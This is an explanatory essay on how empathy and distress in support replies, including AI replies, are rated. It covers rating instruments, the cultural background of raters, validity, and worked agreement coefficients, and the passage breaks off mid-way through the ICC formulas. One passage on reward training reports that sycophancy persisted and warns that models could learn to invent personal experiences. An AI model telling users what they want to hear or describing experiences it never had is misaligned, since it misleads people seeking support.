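# Rating empathy in model responses: annotator judgments, the annotator's own culture, and the reliability of scores

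## What is being rated, and by whom?

Empathy rating is a way to score emotional support numerically. A rater reads a message from someone in distress and a reply to it, then scores one or both using written instructions. Researchers have used the method on counsellors, strangers in online support forums and, increasingly, AI systems that people turn to for comfort.

Suppose a student writes, "I failed my exams in June and my parents still think I passed. I feel sick every time they ring." A friend answers, "Just tell them. Parents get over these things." A rater can score how distressed the student is, which depends only on the student's message, or how empathic the friend's reply is, which depends on the reply read in light of that message. Now suppose the friend had instead written, "Months of hiding that sounds exhausting. What goes through your head when the phone rings?" The empathy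 score should rise, but the distress score should stay the same because the student's message hasn't changed.

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) presents CultureCare, a dataset of 462 Reddit posts by distressed people from four cultural groups, most with a reply. Raters separately scored the distress in the posts on a three-step scale, from light to high, and the empathy of the replies on a five-step scale.

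The three-step scale measures distress intensity, meaning the strength of the emotional suffering expressed in a message. A rater who has only the text can't score suffering that the writer kept out of it. Raters also aren't supposed to score their own upset, which the psychologist Daniel Batson calls "personal distress". *Nature can suffer, too* contrasts this self-centred reaction to someone else's suffering with concern for the other person. A rater who has just lost a parent may find a post about bereavement hard to read, but that shouldn't affect the score.

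### Which empathy?

"Empathy" is the harder word because people use it for several things. The student's friend may be someone who generally feels with others, which is empathy as a trait. Or the friend may have felt a pang on reading this particular message. Psychologists call that "state empathy", and *Empathy During Crises* distinguishes this response to one situation from the enduring trait. Empathy as an inner experience can also be divided into emotional empathy, which is a reaction to what the other person feels, and cognitive empathy, which is inferring the other person's state of mind. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) sets out that division for people who build language systems.

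A friend's empathy for a student doesn't reach the student until the friend writes something. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) defines empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives so that the person feels understood. The student may or may not feel understood after reading the reply. The psychologist Barrett-Lennard joined these stages into a cycle, which *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* applies to counselling: one person senses what another feels (resonance), communicates that understanding (expressed empathy), and the other perceives it as understanding (received empathy).

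The cycle can break at any point, and there is good evidence that it often breaks between feeling empathy and expressing it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support by text to a large language model (LLM) playing someone with a problem such as a lost job or a death in the family. Participants completed two questionnaires on trait empathy, and other LLMs scored their messages for six behaviours, including validating emotions and giving unsolicited advice. Trait empathy explained less than 0.5% of the variation in those scores. Participants were also poor judges of their own messages. After the conversations, 87% reported having shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood, while the LLM raters judged that 9% had done so effectively.

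Part of that last gap probably arises because the LLM raters and the people who wrote the messages were judging different things. The LLM raters looked for whether the supporter paraphrased the other person's experience. Someone who writes "God, I'm so sorry, I know exactly what that's like" hasn't done that, but may sincerely believe they have shown understanding. The questionnaire result, however, doesn't depend on how people judged their own messages, and it shows that how empathic a person is tells you almost nothing about how their messages will score.

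There is a further reason to rate only the words when the reply comes from an AI. Trait empathy is usually defined by how well an individual understands another's emotions, so scoring an AI system on it would first require deciding whether the system understands anything. Kumar and colleagues set the trait aside to avoid what they call a paradox of semantics. They ask instead how words may make someone feel, which a rater can judge without deciding whether the system understands.

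Some researchers do ask raters about the author's inner state, and the results suggest that raters answer from the text anyway. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) analysed ratings from 641 people who read relationship advice, half of it by humans and half by GPT-4, with the most human-sounding texts of each kind selected for the study. Some readers were told that a human had written the advice, others that an AI had, and the rest were told nothing. Readers then rated their agreement with statements about the author on a scale from 1 to 5. The GPT-4 texts scored higher on whether the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee" (4.08 against 3.56) and on whether the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically (4.23 against 3.92). There was no reliable difference on whether the author seemed to "experience similar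 emotions or situations". Even readers who correctly believed that the advice came from an AI gave it 3.23 on that last statement, slightly above the middle of the scale. The word "seems" probably led them to score how the text sounded, rather than whether GPT-4 had actually had such experiences.

Studies of AI replies rate either the words or their effect, depending on how the question is worded. One common question, "Does the response communicate an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings?", is about the reply itself. Another, about how far "reading the response would make the discloser feel understood", measures perceived empathy, meaning how understood and cared for a reader thinks a reply makes, or would make, the recipient feel. A reply can do well on the first question and badly on the second, for example when it restates a person's situation accurately but coldly.

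### The raters

Four kinds of rater score empathy. The most obvious is the person in distress, who alone knows how the reply felt to receive. That person's score is a first-party rating, and anyone else's is a third-party rating. First-party ratings are often unavailable. The CultureCare posters were anonymous Reddit users, and other people did the scoring. The role-play with 968 supporters had no first party because an LLM played the person in distress.

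Lay readers are the usual substitute. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), 500 people from an online participant pool read support-seekers' posts and each rated four to eight replies without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Such readers are quick to recruit and resemble the public more than specialists do. But they have no training in the rating scheme's definition of empathy, and they have to guess how a reply would affect a stranger.

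Trained experts come from fields such as communication research or clinical psychology. The argument for using them is that some features of a reply are easy to miss if you only ask whether you like it. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) argues that ratings of empathy, helpfulness and preference measure how good an interaction seems, but don't directly identify particular behaviours, such as endorsing what the user has said. The researchers used clinically trained annotators to check their measurements of those behaviours.

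The measurements came from the fourth kind of rater, an LLM judge. This is a language model that receives the conversation, the question and the scale, sometimes with a few worked examples, and returns a score. Its main appeal is that it can score large numbers of responses. *HEART* (2026) compared human and model replies to the same conversations. LLM judges and human raters preferred the same reply in about 80% of pairs, about as often as human raters agreed with each other.

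Scores depend a good deal on who gives them. In the relationship-advice experiment, differences between raters accounted for 27 to 32% of the variation in scores, depending on the statement, and differences between texts for only 19 to 22%, after the analysis allowed for whether a human or GPT-4 wrote them. Some people give high scores more readily than others. Raters may also have grown up with different ideas of what a kind reply looks like, which is why their culture is relevant. An in-culture rater shares the cultural background of the person whose text is being rated, and an out-of-culture rater doesn't.

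### Reliability and validity

Suppose a widower who is barely coping writes, "It's been a bit difficult since the funeral, but one mustn't grumble." Anyone from his own town would understand how much he is struggling. Three raters, working separately, all score his distress as light. Their scores agree perfectly, but all three come from places where grieving people say plainly that they are grieving, and they have mistaken his restraint for mild distress.

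The three scores are reliable but wrong. Scores are reliable when different raters give the same items similar scores, and valid when they measure what researchers say they measure. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because if raters contradict each other, either some of them are mistaken or the rating scheme doesn't suit the material. They add that reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". None of the several coefficients for calculating agreement can detect a prejudice that all the raters share.

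The precondition fits distress better than it fits empathy. There is presumably some fact about how badly the widower is doing, so raters who disagree about it can't all be right. It is less clear that there is a single fact about perceived empathy, because a reply that comforts one bereaved man may strike another as intrusive. Two raters who disagree about the reply may each be right about how some bereaved men would receive it.

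Empathy scores are hard to validate because there is no independent measurement to check them against. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow an approach from social science, which has spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy. Researchers narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition, turn the definition into an instrument, and apply the instrument to get scores. For empathy, the definition might be "words that make the recipient feel understood", and the instrument would include the question, the scale, the guidelines and the choice of raters. Separating the definition from the instrument makes it clearer what a critic is disputing and how to respond. Adding raters, for example, would not answer an objection to the definition, and a critic who accepts the definition may still object that the raters never read the guidelines.

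Researchers can also check what a score correlates with. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, for tests of language models, that a valid measure should correlate with measures of similar things and only with those. Empathy ratings don't always meet this standard. One widely used scheme asks separately about empathy, relevance and fluency, but Kumar and colleagues doubted the three questions were worth separating because experts' answers to them overlapped so heavily. If an empathy score rises whenever the prose is smooth, it is partly measuring fluency.

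Wallach and colleagues say researchers must check an instrument's validity again whenever they use it in a new context. A question that works on posts by American college students might not work on posts by Egyptian students.

### Drawing the boundary of a culture

Choosing in-culture raters requires deciding where a culture begins and ends. In psychology, culture generally means the norms of behaviour and thought that members of a group share and that differ from those of other groups. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* gives this as the common core of many definitions, and notes that the group is most often a nation, though some studies compare ethnic groups. Researchers cannot observe shared norms directly when recruiting raters, so they use an observable proxy. Among 90 language-technology papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), 37 used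 geographical region, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) notes that religion and ethnicity are also used. Researchers can also ask people which culture they belong to.

These choices can place the same person in different cultures. Suppose a woman born in Cairo to Egyptian parents has lived in Munich for twenty years and posts about her divorce in English. She is German by country, grouped with Americans and Britons by language, and Arab by ethnicity, while she might call herself Egyptian, Bavarian or both. Whether a rater from Munich counts as in-culture for her post depends on which of these the researchers chose. After surveying more than 375 papers, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, conclude that these stand-ins for culture capture different aspects of it and are "not conceptually equivalent". They also warn that the stand-ins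 can falsely make a culture look fixed and uniform.

Liu and colleagues did not use language to define the cultures in CultureCare, because people can express distress shaped by their culture in any language. They searched mental-health forums for cultural keywords and cultural forums for mental-health keywords, then had annotators discard posts that didn't belong, such as one by a person who lived in Germany and posted on a German forum but wasn't culturally German. This is more careful than sorting by country, but it relies a good deal on the annotators' sense of who counts as German. The four groups in the dataset (Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish) also differ in kind. The Arabic posters come from Syria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, while "Jewish" can refer to a religion, an ethnicity or both.

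### What the scores are for

These questions matter to more than specialists because the scores are used outside journals. Researchers, for example, use them to compare models with each other and with people. The finding that LLM replies often seem more empathic than human ones is based on ratings of this kind.

Developers also train models on them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, built a training reward out of Barrett-Lennard's cycle, with separate scores for resonance, expression and reception. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) gives the working details of one run with this recipe. For each prompt the model under training wrote eight replies. A second model scored each of them from 1 to 5 on the three dimensions, and the empathy part of the reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores after rescaling:

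reward = 3 / (1/resonance + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A harmonic mean falls sharply when one score is low. Rescaled scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25, so a reply can't make up for missing the user's need by sounding warm. Training then pushed the model towards replies with higher rewards, which also included smaller terms for length and general quality. Empathy scores went up, but sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not go away. No person in distress supplied the reward at any point, and if the judging model gives high scores to only a narrow range of caring replies, the trained model will learn to produce that range.

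Some researchers also claim that a system is fit to comfort people. Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation*, reviewed 19 studies of chatbots built to show empathy in mental-health care. Five studies explicitly defined empathy, and their definitions had little in common. One was about feeling the emotions of others, and another was about giving the impression of a credible conversation partner who can offer "a detached point of view on things". Five studies evaluated the chatbot's empathy directly, all through users' own reports. Only one study used both users and experts as raters, and its experts rated fluency. The reviewers called for clear definitions and standard scales. They also concluded that chatbots with good empathic performance were already available to users of mental-health services and showed promise for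 helplines.

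## How are empathy and distress turned into numbers?

A rating instrument has a question, a scale and, usually, anchors, which are short descriptions or examples of what particular scores mean. Researchers haven't settled on one instrument for empathy or for distress, and the same reply can score near the top of one scale but in the bottom half of another.

### A single score for empathy

The simplest instruments consist of one question about the whole reply. A much-cited version comes from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 conversations in which one online worker described an emotional situation and another responded. As reproduced by Kumar and colleagues, who compared four instruments, the question is whether the responses showed "an understanding of the feelings of the person sharing their experience", rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Those labels don't define the difference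 between a 3 and a 4.

CultureCare also uses five steps, but Liu and colleagues supply a description and an example for each:

| Score | Label | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not empathetic at all | "Everyone has problems. Just get over it." |
| 2 | Slightly empathetic | "Oh, that's unfortunate." |
| 3 | Moderately empathetic | "That sounds tough. I'm sorry you're dealing with that." |
| 4 | Quite empathetic | "I can see why you feel that way." |
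| 5 | Very empathetic | "I'm here for you, and I really understand what you're going through" |

Raters in medical studies are often asked to score "the empathy or bedside manner provided". Ayers and colleagues used that wording in 2023 to compare ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to patients' questions on Reddit. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, adapted it to score eight chatbots. Their labels are "not empathetic" (1), "slightly empathetic" (2), "moderately empathetic" (3), "empathetic" (4) and "very empathetic" (5). They told raters to consider whether a reply would make a potential user feel understood, respected, supported and not judged, and to ignore its medical accuracy. Like Ayers and colleagues, they then counted any score of 4 or more as "high empathy". This cutoff makes results easy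 to report, but it puts moderately empathetic replies in the same group as those that are not empathetic.

Empathy scores seem to reflect bedside manner more broadly, including qualities such as clear organisation that few people would call empathy. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, asked 1,454 people to imagine being a patient who had posted a question, and to rate how empathic one answer was from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Trained research assistants separately coded the same answers for 13 features, such as reassurance, jargon and whether the writer seemed rushed. Validation, reassurance and similar features predicted higher empathy scores. Chatbot answers also scored higher when they seemed unhurried and collaborative, and doctors' answers scored higher when they were clearly structured and encouraged the patient to follow up.

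The scores also depended on who participants thought had written the answer. Chatbot answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when participants believed a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. Ratings of quality, trust, liking and overall goodness followed the same pattern. I would read a score on this item as approval of the whole answer, with empathy as one part of it.

### Scoring the parts of a reply

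Other instruments measure particular things a reply does. The best known is EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Raters look for three ways of communicating empathy and score each 0 (no communication), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below respond to someone who wrote "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

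| | What raters look for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern on the responder's part | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | An understanding of what the person feels or has been through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | An attempt to learn about feelings the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

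A reply that only gives advice or information scores 0 on all three, and so does an offensive or abusive one.

Raters also highlight the words that led them to each score, which can help explain disagreements. In one conversation that Kumar and colleagues discuss, a crowdworker scored the interpretation as strong while experts scored it as weak. The highlights show that they had scored different sentences. The experts highlighted "Being alone is difficult", and the crowdworker highlighted "I reconnected with an old friend".

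Sharma and colleagues also add the three scores into a total out of 6. This treats a 2 (strong) as meaning much the same on each scale, which their own data make doubtful. In their 10,143 hand-scored replies, about 90% of those containing any interpretation scored 2 for it, but only about 14% of those containing any emotional reaction scored 2 for that. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) keeps the three scores separate and has models predict each one.

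The Perceived Empathy instrument measures the likely effect of a reply with nine items, each rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). For six of them, raters judge how far "reading the response would make the discloser feel" understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. For the other three, they judge how much emotional support the responder gave, how much practical support, and how much effort went into the reply. These three aren't really about perceived empathy, and a reader can only guess at effort.

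Kumar and colleagues built the fourth instrument in their comparison, Lend an Ear, partly from research on counselling and on how doctors talk to patients. Raters score six behaviours from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much):

- validating the other person's emotions
- asking questions that encourage them to say more
- paraphrasing to show understanding
- giving unsolicited advice
- shifting the focus to oneself
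- dismissing the other person's emotions

The last three are faults, so a high score on them is bad, and anyone averaging the scores must first reverse these three (a 5 becomes a 1). EPITOME, by contrast, gives no credit for abuse but has no penalty for milder faults. A supporter who writes "I'm so sorry, but it's really not a big deal" can earn credit for the apology and lose nothing for the dismissal.

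### One reply under four instruments

Suppose a student failed their exams in June, hid it from their parents and now feels sick whenever their parents ring. A friend replies, "Oh no, I'm so sorry. I failed my second year and hid it from my mum until Christmas, and I felt sick the whole time. You have to tell them this weekend. What happened?"

A rater who follows each instrument closely might score the reply like this. The last column shows each result on a common scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 100, the highest.

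| Instrument | Scores | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions 2, interpretations 2, explorations 1 (total 5 of 6) | 83 |
| Perceived Empathy | Understood 5, validated 5, affirmed 4, accepted 5, cared for 5, seen 5, emotional support 4, practical support 6, effort 4 (average 4.8) | 63 |
| CultureCare | 3 | 50 |
| Lend an Ear | Validating 3, asking 2, paraphrasing 1, advice 5, self-focus 4, dismissing 1 (average 2.3 with faults reversed) | 33 |

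Another rater could easily score some of these responses a point higher or lower. The gap between EPITOME and Lend an Ear would probably remain, because they treat the friend's story about failing second year in opposite ways. EPITOME counts describing a similar experience as a strong interpretation (one of its examples is "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified"), while Lend an Ear counts it as shifting the focus to oneself. CultureCare's annotators label self-disclosure separately, as one of several support strategies, and the empathy anchors don't specify how much it should count toward the score.

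Scoring of the advice also differs. "You have to tell them this weekend" raises the practical-support score in Perceived Empathy and counts as a fault in Lend an Ear. It doesn't change the score in EPITOME, because the reply does other things too.

So two studies can both report high empathy for replies that have little in common. The problem is worse if a developer uses the scores for training, because a model rewarded under EPITOME could learn to describe experiences it has never had, such as panic attacks.

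### Norms inside the anchors

On CultureCare's empathy scale, the top score is for a reply that "fully connects with and validates others' emotions". In the example, the writer does this explicitly, telling the person that they are there for them, understand, and want to know how to help. Suppose the student's aunt instead writes, "Come to us on Friday. I'll make the lamb, and I'll sit next to you while you ring them." She doesn't name or explicitly validate any feeling. A rater who compared her reply with the examples would struggle to give it more than a 3, though the student might well prefer it to any of the examples.

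A generous rater could fairly argue that the aunt offers the "deep understanding and support" that the written description of a 5 also mentions. But people use examples to settle hard cases, and every example on the upper half of the scale is a statement about feelings.

Other instruments also give higher scores to replies that name emotions. EPITOME rates an emotional reaction as strong only if the responder names an emotion. *What Users Cannot See* gives its highest score for emotional validation to replies that identify feelings the person hasn't mentioned, such as a sense of betrayal behind the hurt. Some people would find such a reply perceptive, but someone who had deliberately left out the betrayal might find it intrusive.

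Lend an Ear's rule against unsolicited advice is also a norm that not everybody follows. Suggestions were the most common kind of support in all four of CultureCare's cultural groups. That doesn't prove that the recipients welcomed them, but the rule would lower the scores of responses that try to help in this ordinary way.

A scale needs a standard of good support to rank replies, so including one in the anchors isn't a mistake. But a rater who disagrees with that standard has no way to record the disagreement, and their score looks the same as one from a rater who agrees.

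### When several questions measure one thing

If raters' scores for whether a reply would make someone feel "validated" predict their scores for "affirmed" and "accepted", an instrument with nine questions provides far fewer than nine separate pieces of information.

Statisticians check for this with the variance inflation factor (VIF). To calculate it for one item, they predict that item's scores from all the other items and find the share of variation that the prediction explains, written R². Then:

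VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

An item's variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1 if the other items explain none of the variation in its scores, 2 if they explain half, and 10 if they explain 90%. A VIF above 10 therefore means that the other items leave less than a tenth of the variation unexplained. Kumar and colleagues calculated VIFs from experts' scores and found values above 10 for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy items and all three EmpatheticDialogues items (empathy, relevance and fluency).

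The VIF doesn't show which of two explanations is right. Replies that make people feel accepted may also tend to make them feel seen, or raters may form one overall impression and score every item from it. Either way, a study that reports that AI scored higher on "understood", "validated" and "seen" has probably found one result rather than three.

Psychologists often write overlapping items on purpose and average the answers. The average is steadier than the answer to any single item because one careless answer has less effect on it. Overlap becomes misleading when researchers treat the result for each item as a separate finding.

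### Presence first, then strength

A single scale can blur the difference between whether a reply shows a behaviour and how strongly it shows it. *What Users Cannot See* rates the two separately for nine behaviours. The rater first answers a yes-or-no question, which the researchers call a gate. For emotional validation, the gate is "Does the reply refer to the client's emotional state?" If the answer is yes, the rater scores the strength of the behaviour from 1 to 4. A no counts as 0 on the same scale.

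The researchers give three reasons for the extra step. First, readers can easily understand that 18.6% of replies heightened emotions, whereas an average strength would mean little to them. Second, yes-or-no answers avoid a problem with weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, which becomes unstable when a behaviour is rare. Third, these answers let researchers distinguish a rater who missed a behaviour from one who noticed it but misjudged its strength.

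I think that last advantage is the most important, but it depends on the gates and anchors being consistent with each other, and here they sometimes aren't. The example for the lowest validation score is "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal." This refers to the person's emotional state, so it passes the gate and scores 1, while a practical reply that never mentions feelings scores 0. On the combined scale, dismissing someone's feelings therefore counts as more validating than not mentioning them. For esteem support, which means affirming the person's worth, a score of 1 is labelled "No Warmth / Absent", even though a rater should only give that score after deciding that the reply says something positive about the person.

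### Distress in the message

CultureCare's annotators also decided whether distress was present before scoring it. They marked 1,729 passages in which the poster expressed distress, nearly four per post, and scored each one. The scale starts at 1 because they scored only marked passages.

| Score | What the anchor describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (light) | Subtle emotion, mildly expressed | "I had a bit of a rough day." |
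| 2 (moderate) | Clear emotion with a noticeable effect, but not overwhelming | "I'm feeling down and could use some cheering up." |
| 3 (high) | Intense, strongly emphasised emotion | "I'm absolutely devastated." |

These anchors describe how emphatically people write. The widower mentioned earlier, who found things "a bit difficult since the funeral", wrote almost the same sentence as the example for light distress. A rater from his town who knows how much he is holding back has to choose between scoring the distress he feels and following the instructions. Raters who share a writer's culture can correct for restraint only if the scale allows it.

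*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) is a collection of nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages, rated for emotions instead of distress. Fluent speakers selected every emotion that applied from anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, or marked the text as neutral. They then rated each emotion's intensity as 0 (none), 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high). Anyone who wants a distress score has to construct it, perhaps from sadness and fear, and different ways of combining the ratings will rank the same texts differently.

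The ratings also have an unusual target, "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt". This is a prediction about other readers, and the wording does not specify which readers count as "most people".

Each text has several raters, so the researchers also need a rule for combining their scores. An emotion counts as present if at least two raters give it 1 or more and the average is above 0.5. The final intensity is the average rounded up. Suppose five raters score the sadness in a text:

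- Scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 average 0.4, so the text has no sadness label, although two people saw some.
- Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 average 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so the text counts as moderately sad, although four of the five raters called it low.

An average can hide how much raters disagree. Scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 have the same average as scores of 0, 0, 3 and 3, but the first four raters roughly agree, while the others are split over whether the writer is sad at all. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, used BRIGHTER's individual English ratings to separate the two situations. They found that people can disagree about whether an emotion is present but mostly agree on its strength once they see it. A split between "none" and "high" on a post from someone in trouble deserves a second look.

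### The reader's own distress

Some datasets contain a column called "distress" that measures something else entirely. Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, asked 403 people to read five news articles each, chosen because they were likely to evoke empathy. After each article, participants rated how far 14 adjectives described their own state, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The adjectives come from a questionnaire by Batson:

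- Empathic concern: warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved, compassionate.
- Personal distress: worried, upset, troubled, perturbed, grieved, disturbed, alarmed, distressed.

The average of each group gave the participant separate scores for empathy and distress. Participants then described their reaction in a message of 300 to 800 characters, as if writing to friends. One person, writing about the murder of two women, scored 4.0 for empathy and 5.5 for distress. Across the dataset, the two scores had a correlation of 0.45, so people who felt more of one tended to feel more of the other, but the scales weren't interchangeable.

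Buechel and colleagues chose self-report because they considered outsiders' scores a weak substitute for those of the person who has the feeling. The drawback is that each score comes from one person, with no second rater to check it, so they used several overlapping adjectives and averaged the ratings.

A reader's distress can easily differ from the writer's. "My daughter died on Tuesday. The funeral is on Friday." contains no emphatic language, so a rater could justify a 1 on CultureCare's scale, but it would make many readers very upset. "I'm absolutely devastated, they've cancelled my favourite show" closely matches the anchor for a 3 but would upset almost nobody. A model trained on Buechel and colleagues' scores learns to estimate how upset people are by something they have read. A support service that used it to decide which posts needed urgent attention would be sorting them by the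 reader's distress instead of the writer's.

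## How is agreement between raters calculated?

Researchers use an agreement coefficient to summarise how closely raters' scores for the same replies match. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and for most coefficients a value near 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance. Several coefficients are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same scores.

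Suppose raters X and Y score five replies for empathy from 1 to 5:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D | Reply E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Y gives every reply exactly one point more than X does. They never give the same score, but they put the replies in the same order and see the same gaps between them. Whether this is good agreement depends on the question:

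| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do the two scores match? | 0% |
| Correlation | Does a straight line predict one rater's scores from the other's? | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC | Do the raters see the same differences between replies, ignoring leniency? | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | Could one rater's score stand in for the other's? | 0.77 |
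| Quadratic-weighted kappa | How much smaller are the disagreements than chance would produce, given how each rater uses the scale? | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | How much smaller are they than chance would produce if the raters were interchangeable? | 0.72 |

The correlation is the least demanding measure. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that two raters can correlate perfectly while one always scores higher. They can also correlate perfectly while disagreeing about how much better one reply is than another. If X gave four replies 2, 3, 3 and 4 and Y gave them 1, 3, 3 and 5, the correlation would be 1.00, although Y's gap between the worst and best replies is twice as large. The consistency ICC would be 0.80.

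### Weighted kappa

The original version of kappa, from 1960, compares how often two raters match with how often they would match by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of replies on which the scores match, which is 0 here. Pe is the share expected to match if each rater assigned their own scores to the replies at random. X and Y each give a 2 to one reply in five, so they would both give a 2 to the same reply about 4% of the time. Matching 3s add 4% and matching 4s add 8%, so Pe is 0.16. Kappa is then −0.19, which means X and Y agree less often than chance would predict.

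That is a harsh verdict on two people who are always one point apart. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Its inventor, Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − (Σ wij Oij) / (Σ wij Eij)

- i is a score that X could give and j a score that Y could give.
- Oij is the observed share of replies that got i from X and j from Y.
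- Eij is the share expected by chance, which is the share of X's scores equal to i multiplied by the share of Y's scores equal to j.
- wij is the penalty for that combination. With quadratic weights it is (i − j)², so a two-point disagreement costs four times as much as a one-point disagreement.
- Σ means adding up over every combination of i and j.

The easiest way to do this by hand is to pair every score from X with every score from Y and write down the squared differences:

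| | Y: 2 | Y: 3 | Y: 4 | Y: 5 | Y: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1 | **1** | 4 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| X: 2 | 0 | **1** | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| X: 3 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 4 | 4 |
| X: 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| X: 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The bold cells are the pairs that really occurred, where both scores belong to the same reply. Their average is 1, which is the observed disagreement. All 25 cells add up to 93, and 93 / 25 = 3.72 is the average disagreement if X's and Y's scores had nothing to do with each other. Then:

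κw = 1 − 1 / 3.72 = 0.73

The choice of penalty can change weighted kappa substantially. Some researchers use linear weights, where a two-point disagreement is penalized only twice as much as a one-point disagreement. For X and Y, linear weights lower weighted kappa to 0.36. Readers of a paper that reports "weighted kappa" therefore need to know which weights it used. Kumar and colleagues used quadratic weights to compare experts, crowdworkers and LLMs.

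### Krippendorff's alpha

Weighted kappa is for two raters who have both scored everything. Real datasets are often messier. In the pilot data for Lend an Ear, for example, anywhere from 2 to 11 crowdworkers rated each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of raters and for missing scores. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines them for interval data as:

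Do = Σ ocd (c − d)² / n

De = Σ nc nd (c − d)² / (n(n − 1))

- c and d are any two scores on the scale.
- n is the total number of scores that have at least one partner, meaning another rater's score for the same reply. Here it is 10.
- nc and nd are how many of those scores equal c and d.
- ocd counts how often c and d occur together on the same reply. With two raters, each reply counts twice, once as c with d and once as d with c. With more raters, each pair counts for proportionally less, so that a reply with eleven scores doesn't swamp the others.
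- Σ means adding up over every combination of c and d.

X and Y differ by one point every time, so Do is 1. De is the average squared difference over all 45 possible pairs of the ten scores (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5), regardless of who gave them. The squared differences add up to 161, so De is 161 / 45 = 3.58. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1 / 3.58 = 0.72.

"Interval" means that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa and the ICC make the same assumption, which is debatable for a scale whose steps have labels such as "slightly" and "quite". Alpha can also treat the scores only as ranks, or as unrelated categories (nominal), so that all mismatches count equally. In Krippendorff's worked example, four raters score twelve items, with a few scores missing. Alpha is 0.74 for the nominal setting, 0.82 for ranks and 0.85 for intervals. It rises because most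 of the disagreements are small, and only the last two settings count small disagreements less than large ones.

### Two versions of the ICC

The intraclass correlation coefficient is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between replies. Researchers want this variation because the ratings are meant to tell better replies from worse ones. The unwanted variation comes from the raters, who may be consistently more or less lenient than one another and may also differ unpredictably from reply to reply.

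The consistency version leaves leniency out of the total, while the absolute-agreement version includes it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the formulas for the reliability of a single rater's score:

ICC(C,1) = (MSBS − MSE) / (MSBS + (k − 1) MSE)

ICC(A,1) = (MSBS − MSE) / (MSBS + (k − 1) MSE + (k/n)(MSBM − MSE))

Here n is the number of replies (5) and k the number of raters (2). The C stands for consistency, the A for absolute agreement and the 1 for a single rater. The other terms are mean squares, which measure variation from different sources:

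- MSBS is the variation between replies. Take each reply's average score (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5), subtract the overall average of 3.3, square the results and add them up to get 6.8. Multiply by k and divide by n − 1. The answer is 2 × 6.8 / 4 = 3.4.
- MSBM is the variation between raters. X averages 2.8 and Y averages 3.8, so each is 0.5 from the overall average. Square these distances, add them, multiply by n and divide by k − 1. The answer is 5 × 0.5 / 1 = 2.5.
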